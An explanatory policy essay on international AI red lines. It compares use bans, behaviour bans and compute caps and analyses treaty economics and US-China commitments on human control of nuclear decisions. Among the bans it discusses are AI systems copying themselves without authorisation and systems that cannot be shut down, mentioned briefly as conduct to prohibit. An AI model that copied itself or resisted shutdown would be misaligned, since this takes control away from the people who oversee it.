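# Bans on specific AI uses and behaviours as the economically feasible option

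## What use bans, behaviour bans and capability caps are

Proposals for international rules on artificial intelligence (AI) differ in what they would restrict. Some would ban particular uses of AI, such as giving a system the authority to launch nuclear weapons. Others would ban certain behaviours by the systems themselves, such as copying their own software to new computers without permission. Broader proposals would stop developers from building systems above a certain level of ability, or from using more than a set amount of computation to train them. Supporters of the narrower bans often call them red lines, meaning that they regard the banned uses or behaviours as unacceptable in any circumstances.

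One argument for starting with narrow bans is that they should cost the AI industry little. Using AI to launch missiles or score citizens brings in very little of the industry's income, so even governments that compete with each other might agree to ban those uses. Limits on ability or computation would affect the products that the industry depends on for its income. Whether this argument is right depends on what each kind of rule covers, and the kinds are easy to confuse.

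### Four kinds of rule

A use ban is a rule about what people and organisations may do with an AI system. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, restricts how people may use AI for video surveillance. A behaviour ban is a rule about what the system itself must never do, even when someone asks. *AI red lines*, by members of the World Economic Forum's council on the future of AI, gives the example that an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on a user's behalf) must not spy on people through their webcams, even if spying would help it to meet a legitimate request. Since the user has done nothing wrong and the fault lies in how the system meets the request, the duty to prevent the spying falls largely on the developer.

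Lawmakers can often address the same harm with either a use ban or a behaviour ban. A post on the OECD's AI policy website, *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, illustrates this with surveillance. A use ban forbids anyone to deploy a system to watch public streets, even if the system is capable of it. A behaviour ban requires the developer to build a system that refuses to track the neighbours when its owner wants help with home security, even when the owner tries to trick it. Similarly, a use ban on impersonation forbids people to make a system mimic someone, while a behaviour ban requires that the system never pass itself off as human.

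Whether a ban covers a use or a behaviour affects how governments can enforce it. The World Economic Forum council expects governments to enforce use bans mostly by punishing offenders afterwards, as they do with other human conduct. For behaviour bans, governments can also set design requirements that developers must meet before releasing a product.

A capability cap is a rule against building or releasing a system that can do certain things, whatever people would use it for. ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* calls for a very broad cap that would prohibit developing superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more capable than humans.

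A compute cap limits how much computation a developer may use to train or run an AI system. Computation is usually measured in FLOPs, which are single arithmetic operations, and the size of a training run is the total number it uses. *The Closing Window* (2026) sets out such a cap, adapted from a 2025 proposal by Scher and colleagues. States would prohibit training runs above a threshold and move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres. They would also track chip production to ensure that new chips went only to those centres, and restrict research that could make the threshold useless. People could keep running existing AI systems. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) explains that a cap can instead apply to hardware, limiting the computing capacity available to a developer. Researchers can try to get more out of each operation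 if their operations are capped, or run their chips for longer if their hardware is.

Both kinds of cap apply regardless of purpose. This matters more for AI than for landmines, which have only one use, because most AI products now run on general-purpose models that many businesses build on. One model can review contracts, write software for a hospital and, with different instructions, compile files on dissidents. A use ban forbids compiling the files and leaves the model's other uses on sale. If a regulator instead blocks the model because it can compile the files, customers also lose the contract review and the hospital software. A behaviour ban falls between the two, because the model stays on the market but the developer has to alter it for every customer, including the lawful ones.

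So far governments have mostly written rules about uses. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counts 90 prohibitions that address a use, 24 that address a capability and 13 that address an outcome. Only a fifth of the capability prohibitions are binding, and two fifths name a way to detect a breach. The researchers see a drawback in the preference for uses, because a regulator can test for a capability before release but can enforce a rule about use only after somebody has broken it. The count fits the idea that governments find use bans easier to accept, but it is weak evidence that the reason is economic. Legislators have long forbidden conduct, and may simply have chosen a familiar kind of rule.

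### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

Much of the current discussion goes back to the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a civil society campaign managed by the French Center for AI Safety and the policy organisation The Future Society. They launched it on 22 September 2025, around the opening of the UN General Assembly's 80th session. More than 300 prominent figures and 90 organisations have signed, including 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. The signatories urge governments to reach an international agreement on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026.

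In their detailed plan, the organisers hoped for one of two first steps by the deadline: a General Assembly resolution that welcomed a set of red lines and invited negotiations, or a joint statement in which ministers from willing states launched talks on a binding treaty. The treaty itself would come later and would need a clear list of prohibitions, a way to verify compliance and an independent body to oversee it.

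The organisers offer two lists of examples, without endorsing any particular item. Their examples of unacceptable uses are:

- handing nuclear launch authority, or critical command decisions, to AI systems;
- deploying weapons that kill people without meaningful human control;
- mass surveillance and social scoring, the rating of people by their conduct;
- deceiving users into thinking that an AI system is a human;
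- generating child sexual abuse material, and manipulating minors;
- manipulating large populations with systems more persuasive than human experts.

Their examples under the heading of behaviours are:

- the uncontrolled release of AI agents capable of disrupting critical infrastructure through cyberattacks;
- the deployment of systems that help people to develop weapons of mass destruction;
- the development or deployment of systems capable of copying or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorisation;
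- the development of systems that people cannot shut down immediately if they lose control of them.

Much of the behaviours list is of a different kind. "An AI system must not copy itself without permission" is a behaviour ban, while "Nobody may develop a system capable of copying itself without permission" is a capability cap. The cap could be far more expensive, because a system that can copy itself needs skills that customers pay for, such as writing code and operating servers. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* describes the campaign as built around capability categories, although it also extends to uses. The cost of the campaign's red lines may therefore depend on whether they are worded as behaviour bans or capability caps.

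The campaign's priorities also only partly match existing rules. The organisers report that participants in six workshops across five countries repeatedly identified the same six areas of concern: help with weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, offensive hacking, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. The mapping study found that these areas cover only 43 per cent of the prohibitions it counted. Mass surveillance is on the campaign's list of examples but not among the six.

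The organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines call red lines "the lowest common denominator on which states can agree", because even hostile governments share an interest in avoiding disasters that would cross borders. They point to the nuclear non-proliferation and biological weapons treaties, both agreed during the Cold War. Because this argument rests on fear of catastrophe, it could hold even if the bans were expensive, so long as the catastrophe were bad enough. The treaties are better evidence that rivals will sign bans than that they will comply with them. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union expanded its secret biological weapons programme after joining.

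### Where matters stand in December 2026

Governments have not reached the agreement the campaign asked for, and its deadline is less than a month away. On 7 September the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, Volker Türk, called on the countries that host AI development to agree on red lines. He said that everyone acknowledged the need for governance, "but where is the action?" (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*).

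Most of the action that followed concerned testing. Later that month, leaders and ministers from about twenty countries and the president of the European Commission issued a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They wanted mandatory testing before release and shared reporting of serious incidents. They also suggested an international institution that could convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds, which is closer to a capability cap than to a use ban. They did not name any use they would prohibit. The United States and China were absent, as Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*.

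In Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), dated 9 November, nine governments and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, committed to common evaluation methods, accountability and incident reporting. This declaration also has no list of banned uses. Its closest equivalent to a red line is the developers' promise to install mechanisms that shut down models within their control, which covers part of the campaign's last example.

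In September Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that after they met again in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always have a part in military decisions that use AI. This is close to a use ban, but "a part" could mean anything from making the decision to pressing a button.

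On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres was still asking member states to begin discussions on a framework for managing AI risks (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026), which he wants them to develop within a year (Euronews, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*, 2026). The events of autumn 2026 only partly support the idea that narrow bans are the easiest thing for states to agree on. The two largest rivals moved towards such a ban, but the governments behind the September statement and the Paris declaration endorsed testing and reporting, which don't rule out any particular use.

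### The economic argument and the costs it has to count

The economic argument gives firms and governments a reason to accept narrow bans that does not depend on how much they fear a catastrophe. In its strongest form, the argument is that a developer sells a general-purpose model to many customers for ordinary work, and very few of them want it for launching missiles or building a germ weapon, so banning those uses removes only a small share of sales. If the ban binds every competitor, obeying it puts no firm at a disadvantage. Firms then have little reason to lobby against it, and governments have little growth or tax revenue to lose. Caps on capability or computation threaten the model itself and everything customers do with it, so firms and governments will resist them.

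For example, suppose a developer earns $10 billion a year from one model, including $20 million from agencies that use it to score citizens. A ban on social scoring would cost the developer 0.2 per cent of that revenue, while a rule that keeps the model off the market would cost it the full $10 billion.

But if the developer enforces the ban with a filter that wrongly blocks one per cent of the lawful business, the error costs nearly $100 million, about five times as much as the lost scoring contracts. So revenue from the banned use can be a poor estimate of what a ban costs, and it helps to distinguish three costs.

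Forgone revenue is the sales that a ban outlaws or prevents. Lost advantage is the military or political benefit that a state gives up. For example, a government that stops scoring its citizens may lose a means of controlling them, and that loss does not appear in any company's accounts. Compliance cost is the cost of obeying a ban and demonstrating compliance, including any lawful uses lost as a result. The economic argument is strongest on forgone revenue, but it also needs lost advantage and compliance cost to be small, and some supporters of red lines do not want compliance to be cheap. The World Economic Forum council holds that a useful behavioural red line should bring "non-trivial compliance challenges", well beyond simple output filters, because the aim is to force better safety engineering.

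Opposition to a restriction also depends on who bears the burden. If the cost falls on a few large developers, they will organise against the restriction even if that cost is small relative to the whole economy. If the burden falls on an army or a security service, there will be opposition inside the government that has to sign the agreement.

The AI researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) disagreed about whether red lines would work for systems that do AI research on their own. Participants in different camps raised several difficulties. The more precisely a rule-maker defines a threshold, for example as a score on a particular test, the less closely it tracks the danger it stands for. One researcher at a leading laboratory expected verifying compliance to be "a nightmare". Another participant worried that a line that comes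 too early could hold back useful work and one that comes too late would be useless. Some behaviours are also hard to define. The World Economic Forum council concedes this about "advising on weapons of mass destruction", because what counts as effective advice depends on what the user intends and already knows.

Finally, a ban has to stop some harm that would otherwise happen. States may find it easy to renounce something none of them wanted to do, because they don't have to change their behaviour. Scholars of international agreements define a treaty's depth as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it.

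## Why states find it easier to ban what they would gain little from

States obey most of the treaties they sign, though few treaties set penalties for violations. In the early 1990s a group of scholars took this as evidence that penalties hardly matter. They argued that states that break a treaty have usually misread unclear wording, run short of money or staff, or faced changes they could not control, so advice and financial help do more good than punishment. If these scholars are right, governments could agree to ban even AI uses they would gain a lot from, and expect each other to comply without much enforcement.

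*Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) gives a less encouraging explanation for high compliance with treaties, that states mostly write treaties that require little of them. The paper compares states to school orchestras. A school board member whose district has cut rehearsals attends fifteen concerts there and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. She hears about as many mistakes in both and concludes that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestras in her district may have switched to easier pieces. States also avoid commitments they expect to have trouble keeping, so a high rate of compliance means little until we know how much the treaties require.

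### Why deeper treaties need stronger threats

Downs and colleagues explain the link between depth and punishment with a model of two states that each charge a 100 per cent tariff on the other's goods. Both would gain if both cut their tariffs, but each would gain even more if only the other did, so neither cuts without some threat. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. In the model, the threat is that if one state cheats, both return to their old tariffs for a set number of periods and lose the benefits of the treaty.

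The larger the agreed cut, the more a state can gain by cheating, and this gain grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. A cut of 5 per cent holds if states expect cheating to be punished for two periods. Larger cuts need longer punishments, and even permanent punishment can't sustain a cut above 37.19 per cent, because a state would then gain more by cheating than it would lose by giving up the treaty forever. These figures assume an interest rate of 5 per cent and particular payoffs, so they don't transfer to AI. The same reasoning still applies to AI, in that a small threat is enough to deter a state that has little to gain by cheating.

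The history of arms control fits this fairly well. In two nuclear arms agreements, the United States and the Soviet Union limited themselves to roughly what they already planned to build. In 1972 they agreed to freeze their numbers of land-based intercontinental missile launchers, but the United States was building none at the time and the Soviet Union could finish the ones it had started. Both could go on adding missiles to submarines. Their next agreement, SALT II, cut launchers and bombers but left room for the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent.

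The treaties from the end of the Cold War look much deeper. START, for example, cut the warheads it covered by 40 per cent. Downs and colleagues accept that some deep agreements need little enforcement, but they doubt that these ones were as deep as they look, because the Soviet system that would have built the extra weapons was disappearing. This reply is reasonable, but nobody can observe what a state would have done without a treaty, so a defender of the theory can nearly always find a reason to call a well-kept treaty shallow.

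The Washington Naval Treaty, which limited warships between the world wars, is better evidence for them. It was one of the most ambitious arms control treaties ever written, and its members cheated a lot. Two American aircraft carriers weighed about 36,000 tons against a limit of 33,000, and a Japanese and an Italian cruiser each exceeded their announced size by 20 per cent. The United States missed most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics discouraged it from responding to those it knew about.

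Downs (1998), in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, looked for the same pattern in fifty environmental agreements that the United States had signed. Thirty-five had no enforcement provisions or only non-binding arbitration, while ten named a specific penalty or enforcement procedure. Downs scored each agreement by how much its members had changed their behaviour since signing. These scores correlated with the strength of enforcement at 0.74, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Downs calls the scoring crude. The correlation also doesn't show whether enforcement made states change more, or whether states that meant to change anyway were more willing to accept it.

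Costly rules can work if officials can easily spot a breach and make it expensive. From 1954 to 1978, governments limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, but nobody could watch the discharges, and tankers released three to thirty times the legal amount. Governments then required tankers to carry separate ballast tanks, which were expensive and took up cargo space. Port officials could detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, and detention cost the owner about $20,000 a day. Nearly every owner complied. Companies may likewise comply better with AI rules that regulators can check before release than with bans on particular uses.

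### Which states sign, and what their treaty achieves

Threats against members do not affect states that never join. Barrett (1997), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, therefore treats signing and complying as separate decisions. In Barrett's model, several identical states each decide whether to abstain from a harmful activity. A state loses c by abstaining, and each abstention brings a benefit of d to every state that abstains and b to every state that does not. If z states abstain, each of them gets −c + dz, and each of the others gets bz.

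Barrett gives an example with five states in which b and d are both 3 and c is 4. Each abstention gives every state 3, or 15 in total, and costs the abstaining state 4. The group therefore gains 11 from each abstention, and would gain 55 if all five abstained. But a state that decides alone weighs the cost of 4 against only its own benefit of 3, so it continues the activity.

A treaty helps only a little. A single signatory would lose 1 by abstaining. Two signatories would each get −4 + 6 = 2 by abstaining together, so they do. A third state would get 6 by staying out and −4 + 9 = 5 by joining, so it stays out. Neither signatory leaves, because the other would then stop abstaining and both would get nothing. The treaty ends up with two members, who get 2 each, and three outsiders, who get 6 each, for a total gain of 22 out of a possible 55.

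The five states could try to do better by agreeing that if one leaves, the rest will stop abstaining too. But if one did leave, the remaining four would get 8 each by continuing to abstain and nothing by stopping. Since they are free to renegotiate at any time, nobody would believe the threat.

Barrett's formulas also give the results for other costs:

| Cost of abstaining (c) | States that abstain without a treaty | States that sign | Total gain | Largest possible gain |
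|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | A treaty adds nothing | 65 | 65 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | 22 | 55 |
| 7 | 0 | 3 | 24 | 40 |
| 10 | 0 | 4 | 20 | 25 |
| 13 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 10 |

If abstaining costs a state 2, it gains 1 by abstaining whatever the others do, so all five abstain without a treaty. If abstaining costs 13, all five sign a treaty and gain 2 each. If one left, the other four would each lose 1 by continuing to abstain, so they would stop, and every state would get nothing. Since no state can free-ride on the others, all five stay in.

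From a cost of 4 upwards, where the states face a dilemma, membership rises with the cost, so the model does not show that lower-cost bans attract more members. At a higher cost, members need more partners before abstaining is worthwhile, which makes each partner harder to do without. But the treaty also has less to achieve. In Barrett's most extreme example, 150 countries can all cooperate at a cost of 149 each, for a benefit of 150 each. The low-cost ban that supporters of red lines have in mind belongs in the table's top row, outside the dilemma, where each state keeps the ban because it wants to anyway.

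Whether a ban falls outside the dilemma depends on how its cost to a state compares with what that state gains from its own restraint, not just on how little revenue is forgone. If abstaining cost $4 million and each abstention were worth $3 million to every state, the five states would behave as they would if the figures were in billions. An expensive rule can also fall outside the dilemma. For example, a government might cap its own companies' most advanced systems, whatever other countries did, if it believed those systems endangered its own population. Disagreements about the cost of a cap are therefore partly disagreements about how dangerous the systems are.

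The number of states also matters. Barrett finds that a treaty between only two states can always secure full cooperation, because neither can count on others to keep cooperating if it drops out. This is encouraging for bans that depend mainly on the United States and China. But the model assumes that states are identical and can see what the others do, and neither assumption fits military AI very well.

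Barrett suspects that states' refusal to join is a bigger obstacle than cheating, because the worst a cheating member can do is behave like a non-member. A threat that keeps states from leaving should therefore also deter cheating. Harstad (2024) notes in *On International Cooperation* that a state that refuses to join does so openly, while a member that cheats keeps benefiting from the others' restraint until they notice. With AI, detection could take a long time, because a government can change the software on a military computer without outsiders seeing it.

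### Whether demanding treaties lose members

Harstad reports that economists who study climate agreements often find that "modesty may pay", because weaker agreements can attract more countries. In one standard type of model, at most three countries join a treaty whose members do what is best for them as a group. If the same were true of AI bans, negotiators would have to choose between a strict ban with few members and a weak one with many.

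Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, argues that states have to choose between a broader treaty and a deeper one only if every member must adopt the same policy. In that case, a reluctant state lowers the common standard. If a treaty can set a different level for each member, the reluctant state can join on easier terms while the others keep theirs. In one of Gilligan's examples, four states would each produce 1 unit of pollution without a treaty, and a fifth would produce 2. A treaty among the four leaves total pollution at about 3.5 units. Including the fifth reduces the total to about 2.2, although that state cuts its own pollution by only a third. However, the model assumes that no treaty takes effect until every invited state accepts, which removes the incentive to stay out and free-ride.

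Gilligan's argument is more helpful for caps than for bans. Governments could set different caps on computation for different countries, but a ban sets the limit at zero for everyone. Negotiators can offer a reluctant state more time to comply. Beyond that, they mostly have to narrow the definition of what is banned, which makes the ban shallower for all its members.

The evidence from actual treaties is mixed. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, studied more than 200 global environmental treaties and found that specific obligations reduced participation, but monitoring and enforcement provisions did not. Offers of assistance raised participation substantially, and dispute settlement procedures also tended to raise it. This suggests that campaigners for AI bans may lose more states by spelling out what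 is forbidden than by asking for inspections. However, negotiators may propose inspections mainly when they expect states to accept them, which could hide how much inspections deter states from joining.

### What a treaty can add when states would abstain anyway

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is probably the most admired environmental treaty. Downs and colleagues class it as shallow, since most of the cuts in CFC emissions came before states ratified it. Barrett agrees that it added little for industrial countries, but his reason is that the benefit of a ban was so large relative to its cost that each of them would have wanted one even if no other country acted. A treaty can therefore be shallow even if it deals with something very important.

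The negotiators still had to deal with poorer countries, which had less reason to give up the chemicals, and with factories that could move to countries outside the treaty. Members therefore restricted trade with non-members, and Barrett credits the threat of these restrictions with deterring free-riders. Even an AI ban that every leading power wanted might need a similar measure to stop developers from moving to a country that had not signed.

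A treaty can also reassure states that would give up a military use of AI only if they were confident that their rivals had done the same. Barrett's formulas can describe this if abstentions are worth more to a state that also abstains. Suppose there are two states, and each loses 4 by abstaining. Each abstention, including a state's own, is worth 3 to a state that abstains and 1 to a state that does not. A state that abstains alone has a net loss of 1. If both abstain, each has a net gain of 2, while a state that refuses when the other abstains gains only 1. Each state therefore prefers to abstain once it trusts the other to do so, but neither will go first. Inspectors who could reassure both sides would solve the problem without any threat of punishment.

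Other agreements mainly set a common procedure. Downs's examples are rules for bank transfers between countries and for emergencies at sea, which no state gains by breaking. Shared definitions could serve a similar purpose for AI, but states do not have them yet. The World Economic Forum council notes that countries differ over what counts as defamation and which groups the law protects from discrimination, so a ban on AI systems that defame or discriminate would mean different things in different places. Without a shared definition, a government can't easily tell a rival's breach from an honest disagreement about the rule.

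### Whether narrow bans lead to stronger ones

Supporters of narrow bans often hope that governments will build on them later. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* describes one way this could happen. As diplomats repeat phrases such as "meaningful human control" in Security Council debates and General Assembly resolutions, opposing positions become harder to defend, and the phrases may eventually appear in a treaty. Some scholars of international law go further and recommend deliberately starting with a soft agreement that admits nearly every state, sets few specific targets, requires near-unanimity for decisions and avoids punishments, because they believe states come to want more cooperation as they take part.

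The ozone treaties seem to support this. In the Vienna Convention of 1985, governments promised to cooperate on research and to take appropriate measures, but did not commit to cutting CFCs. Two years later, in the Montreal Protocol, they agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs. In 1990 they decided to phase out these CFCs, and in 1992 they brought the date forward.

However, the rules on ozone were also becoming cheaper to obey as they became stricter. The United States was the largest producer and consumer of CFCs in 1985, and Downs notes that its big chemical firms responded to the evidence of harm by developing substitutes. Companies such as DuPont then had a commercial reason to lobby for the ban. Downs considers changes in technology and prices a more common cause of deeper cooperation than discussion among members.

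The United States had already renounced biological weapons in 1969, so it gave up little by joining the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. In the 1990s member states negotiated over a system of declarations and visits to make up for the convention's lack of inspectors. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put defence and trade secrets at risk, and the talks collapsed. In 2025 President Trump told the UN that his administration would pioneer an AI system to verify the convention, which still has no inspectorate half a century after taking effect.

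The United States gave up little by banning the weapons, but inspections would have burdened drug companies and defence laboratories that had nothing to do with them. AI bans could face the same problem. A government may readily promise never to use AI in a certain way, then refuse to let foreigners examine its models and data centres. Narrow bans are most likely to grow stronger where compliance is easy to check, or where new technology makes it easier.

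Downs also tested the advice to start soft. Of the fifty environmental agreements, fourteen had all the recommended features, and nearly a third of these appeared to have achieved nothing. Seven others began with fewer members and much stronger enforcement, then admitted more states over time. The typical agreement among these seven was 53 per cent deeper on Downs's scale, and the difference remained significant after allowing for size. Despite their strict rules, their membership grew by an average of 308 per cent. However, the comparison covers only 21 agreements, all environmental, and the founders of the seven stricter ones may have chosen strict rules because they already agreed with each other.

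In world trade, deeper commitments also came with stronger enforcement. Under the GATT, the earlier trade agreement, a country that lost a dispute could veto the ruling. When governments created the World Trade Organization, they reduced many trade barriers and agreed that rulings would take effect unless every member objected. Downs and colleagues believe that governments would not have accepted the deeper cuts without the stronger enforcement.

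A small, strict agreement is useful only if it achieves something without the states that stay out. Downs thinks the 1997 landmine treaty is useful even without Russia, China and India, because many of the countries that wanted it had millions of mines in their own soil. A security agreement that leaves out the most reluctant states can be nearly worthless. This would probably be true of an AI weapons ban without the United States or China, but a smaller group of countries could still protect their own citizens from social scoring.

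A ban can also become harder to keep over time. Downs and colleagues saw signs in 1996 that the system for preventing the spread of nuclear weapons was weakening as the weapons became relatively cheaper. AI systems are becoming more capable every few months, so a use that offers an army little today could offer it a lot in five years. States that now keep a ban out of self-interest would then have to give up something valuable to comply. This is a good reason to sign early, while states give up little, and to agree on inspections at the same time.

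### The dispute over the Global Call

The organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines chose to give up detail to win support. Segerie, who works at the French Center for AI Safety, defended this choice online. The organisers left the word "extinction" out of the central message because it would have put off most of the heads of state and organisations they wanted as signatories. They also kept specific red lines out of the main text, partly because they themselves could not agree on the wording. The findings of Bernauer and colleagues suggest this was a sensible way to gather signatures, since specific obligations drive states away.

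Critics reply that the campaign's idea of a red line is too vague to mean much. They say a red line should be a clear threshold that triggers a drastic response when someone crosses it, and they find few such thresholds even among the campaign's examples. They argue that the campaign's definition would also cover a ban on AI that threatens many people's jobs, and almost any other regulation of AI. They also worry that signatories thought they were endorsing quite different things and will disagree once somebody has to write the rules.

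Segerie answers that the Call was a first step and that negotiators should settle the wording. Having a line may matter more than exactly where it is drawn. Regulators of nuclear plants and aircraft work with limits such as a one in 10,000 chance of catastrophe per year, though the exact number is a convention. A technical body could translate a treaty's general prohibitions into tests and update them as the science improves. The campaigners have started on this work. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) reports on a follow-up meeting in London of more than 140 leaders and experts.

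The comparison with nuclear plants is useful up to a point. A regulator can close a nuclear plant, so even an arbitrary number has consequences for the operator. The Global Call for AI Red Lines also asks for robust enforcement, and for red lines that "build upon and enforce existing global frameworks and voluntary corporate commitments". Turning companies' existing promises into law would be shallow if the companies were keeping them. If they were not, it would be much deeper, and the companies could be expected to resist.

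In *Smokey, This is not 'Nam*, Manheim (2026) doubts that red lines are being kept. In Manheim's account, companies release a dangerous ability first and everyone then argues about definitions, whereas people who talk about red lines tend to assume that everyone will notice the ability and something will change. Early proposals treated letting AI systems act freely online as something to avoid or watch closely, but companies now sell it as a product. Claude Opus 4.6 did so well on most of Anthropic's automated tests of autonomy that those tests could no longer help to rule out the next level of danger. Manheim asked in February which red lines would be left to enforce by the end of 2026.

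Some of these examples are weaker than others, since companies that sell online agents have not broken any agreement, and passing a test of autonomy is different from escaping human control. But Manheim's main worry does not depend on them. In a discussion below the post, Manheim supports red lines backed by enforcement and objects to drawing more without it, because each line that people ignore makes the next one easier to ignore. Moving a line after it has been crossed does not reduce the danger it was meant to prevent. Manheim fears that if AI-assisted terrorists killed dozens of people, the public might see it as just another crossed line.

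Karl von Wendt, whose earlier post on red lines Manheim had cited, replied that murders do not make criminal law pointless, and that past failures are a reason to work harder to agree on rules. But police and courts enforce criminal law, so the comparison partly supports Manheim. Nobody has measured whether ignored AI declarations weaken later ones. The soft environmental agreements that achieved nothing show that weak rules can fail to develop into stronger ones, but not that they make things worse.

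Manheim would rather governments learned to monitor advanced AI systems and prepared to shut them down if necessary, without first agreeing on every limit. Segerie wants an inspectorate for AI companies, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which would do some of the same work. Either would make a narrow ban more credible and could later help enforce a stricter one, but both would cost far more than a promise not to do something that few governments want to do.

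## Keeping AI out of nuclear launch decisions

A ban on letting machines decide to launch nuclear weapons ought to be the easiest AI ban to agree on, because no company earns anything from the practice, the possible harm is enormous, and no government has announced a plan to adopt it. The United States and China endorsed the principle in 2024. Yet none of the nine states with nuclear weapons voted for a wider version in the UN General Assembly a year later.

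### What Biden and Xi agreed

When Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). They also stressed that both countries should develop military AI prudently. The one-sentence nuclear commitment does not define control or include any means of checking compliance. It creates no legal duty because, as Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* points out, the declaration was not a formal agreement.

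Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, made modest claims for the agreement. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), he told reporters that the two countries had never made such a statement before, but that there was no imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons to AI. He worried that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on anything in either field, and saw this as a simple place to start. A reporter said that China had recently refused to join a similar statement in Seoul, and asked what had changed. Sullivan replied only that the two sides had not had this agreement a year earlier and now they did. Asked whether Donald Trump, who was about to take office, would honour it, Sullivan said the administration had no assurances.

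The United States had already adopted a broader rule for itself in a memorandum on AI and national security, which Biden issued three weeks before Lima. Liang (2024), in *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security*, reports that his administration wanted a human "in the loop" for informing nuclear decisions as well as for executing them. The sentence agreed with China covers only the decision itself.

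### Talks between Washington and Beijing since then

Official talks on AI resumed slowly under Trump. He and Xi discussed AI regulation at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the planned talks as the first US-China dialogue on AI under the new administration. Trump claimed "a very good understanding" with China on denuclearisation, but China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, did not mention nuclear arms control in a statement on the Beijing visit, according to Arms Control Today's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*.

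When Xi visited Washington in September, the two governments agreed on the AI safety channel and on a dialogue to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits. The White House calls it the Super Intelligence Dialogue, "super intelligence" being the Trump administration's term for AI. They planned the next exchange by November, which Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) took as a reference to the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen. According to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026), Xi said in Washington that AI development should always remain under human control, just after Trump posted that AI should stay "exactly where it is".

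The understanding on military AI that Treasury Secretary Bessent announced after Shenzhen is wider and vaguer than the 2024 sentence. AsiaOne quotes him saying both sides agree that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being ...". A nuclear strike is surely a major operation, but Bessent did not mention nuclear weapons in the remarks AsiaOne reported. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the understanding will work. The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December.

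Russia is not party to any of this. Vladimir Putin joined Trump and Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the three leaders issued a short joint text, printed in full in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). They repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The declaration does not mention AI, though the leaders could have added the 2024 sentence with no obvious downside. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with the summit's decisions (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*).

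Researchers in both countries have proposed more specific rules. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai take part in a dialogue on AI and national security that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (Baptista and Chen, 2026) describes the proposals the two published in September. Jiang wants explicit bans on AI independently deciding to use nuclear weapons and on AI autonomously attacking nuclear command systems. Sisson would let only humans start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. An autonomous system might malfunction or exceed its instructions, and the country under attack could have only minutes to judge whether its rival had ordered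 the attack.

Jiang also proposes a military hotline for AI incidents, so that one government could tell the other that an operation was accidental or still under investigation. The existing US-China hotline gives reason for doubt, because Chinese officials did not answer American calls in February 2023, when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University explains that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the Americans until the top leadership has decided how to respond, which can take days. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

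### How the nuclear states voted at the UN

On 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), on nuclear command, control and communications. These are the sensors, computers, staff and radio links a state uses to detect an attack, plan a response and pass on orders. The Assembly demanded that humans keep "control and oversight" of these systems, including any that use AI. It urged nuclear states to publish doctrines stating that the systems will not start decisions on nuclear use by themselves, and to tell other governments voluntarily how they put this into practice. It also put the subject on the agenda for its 2026 session.

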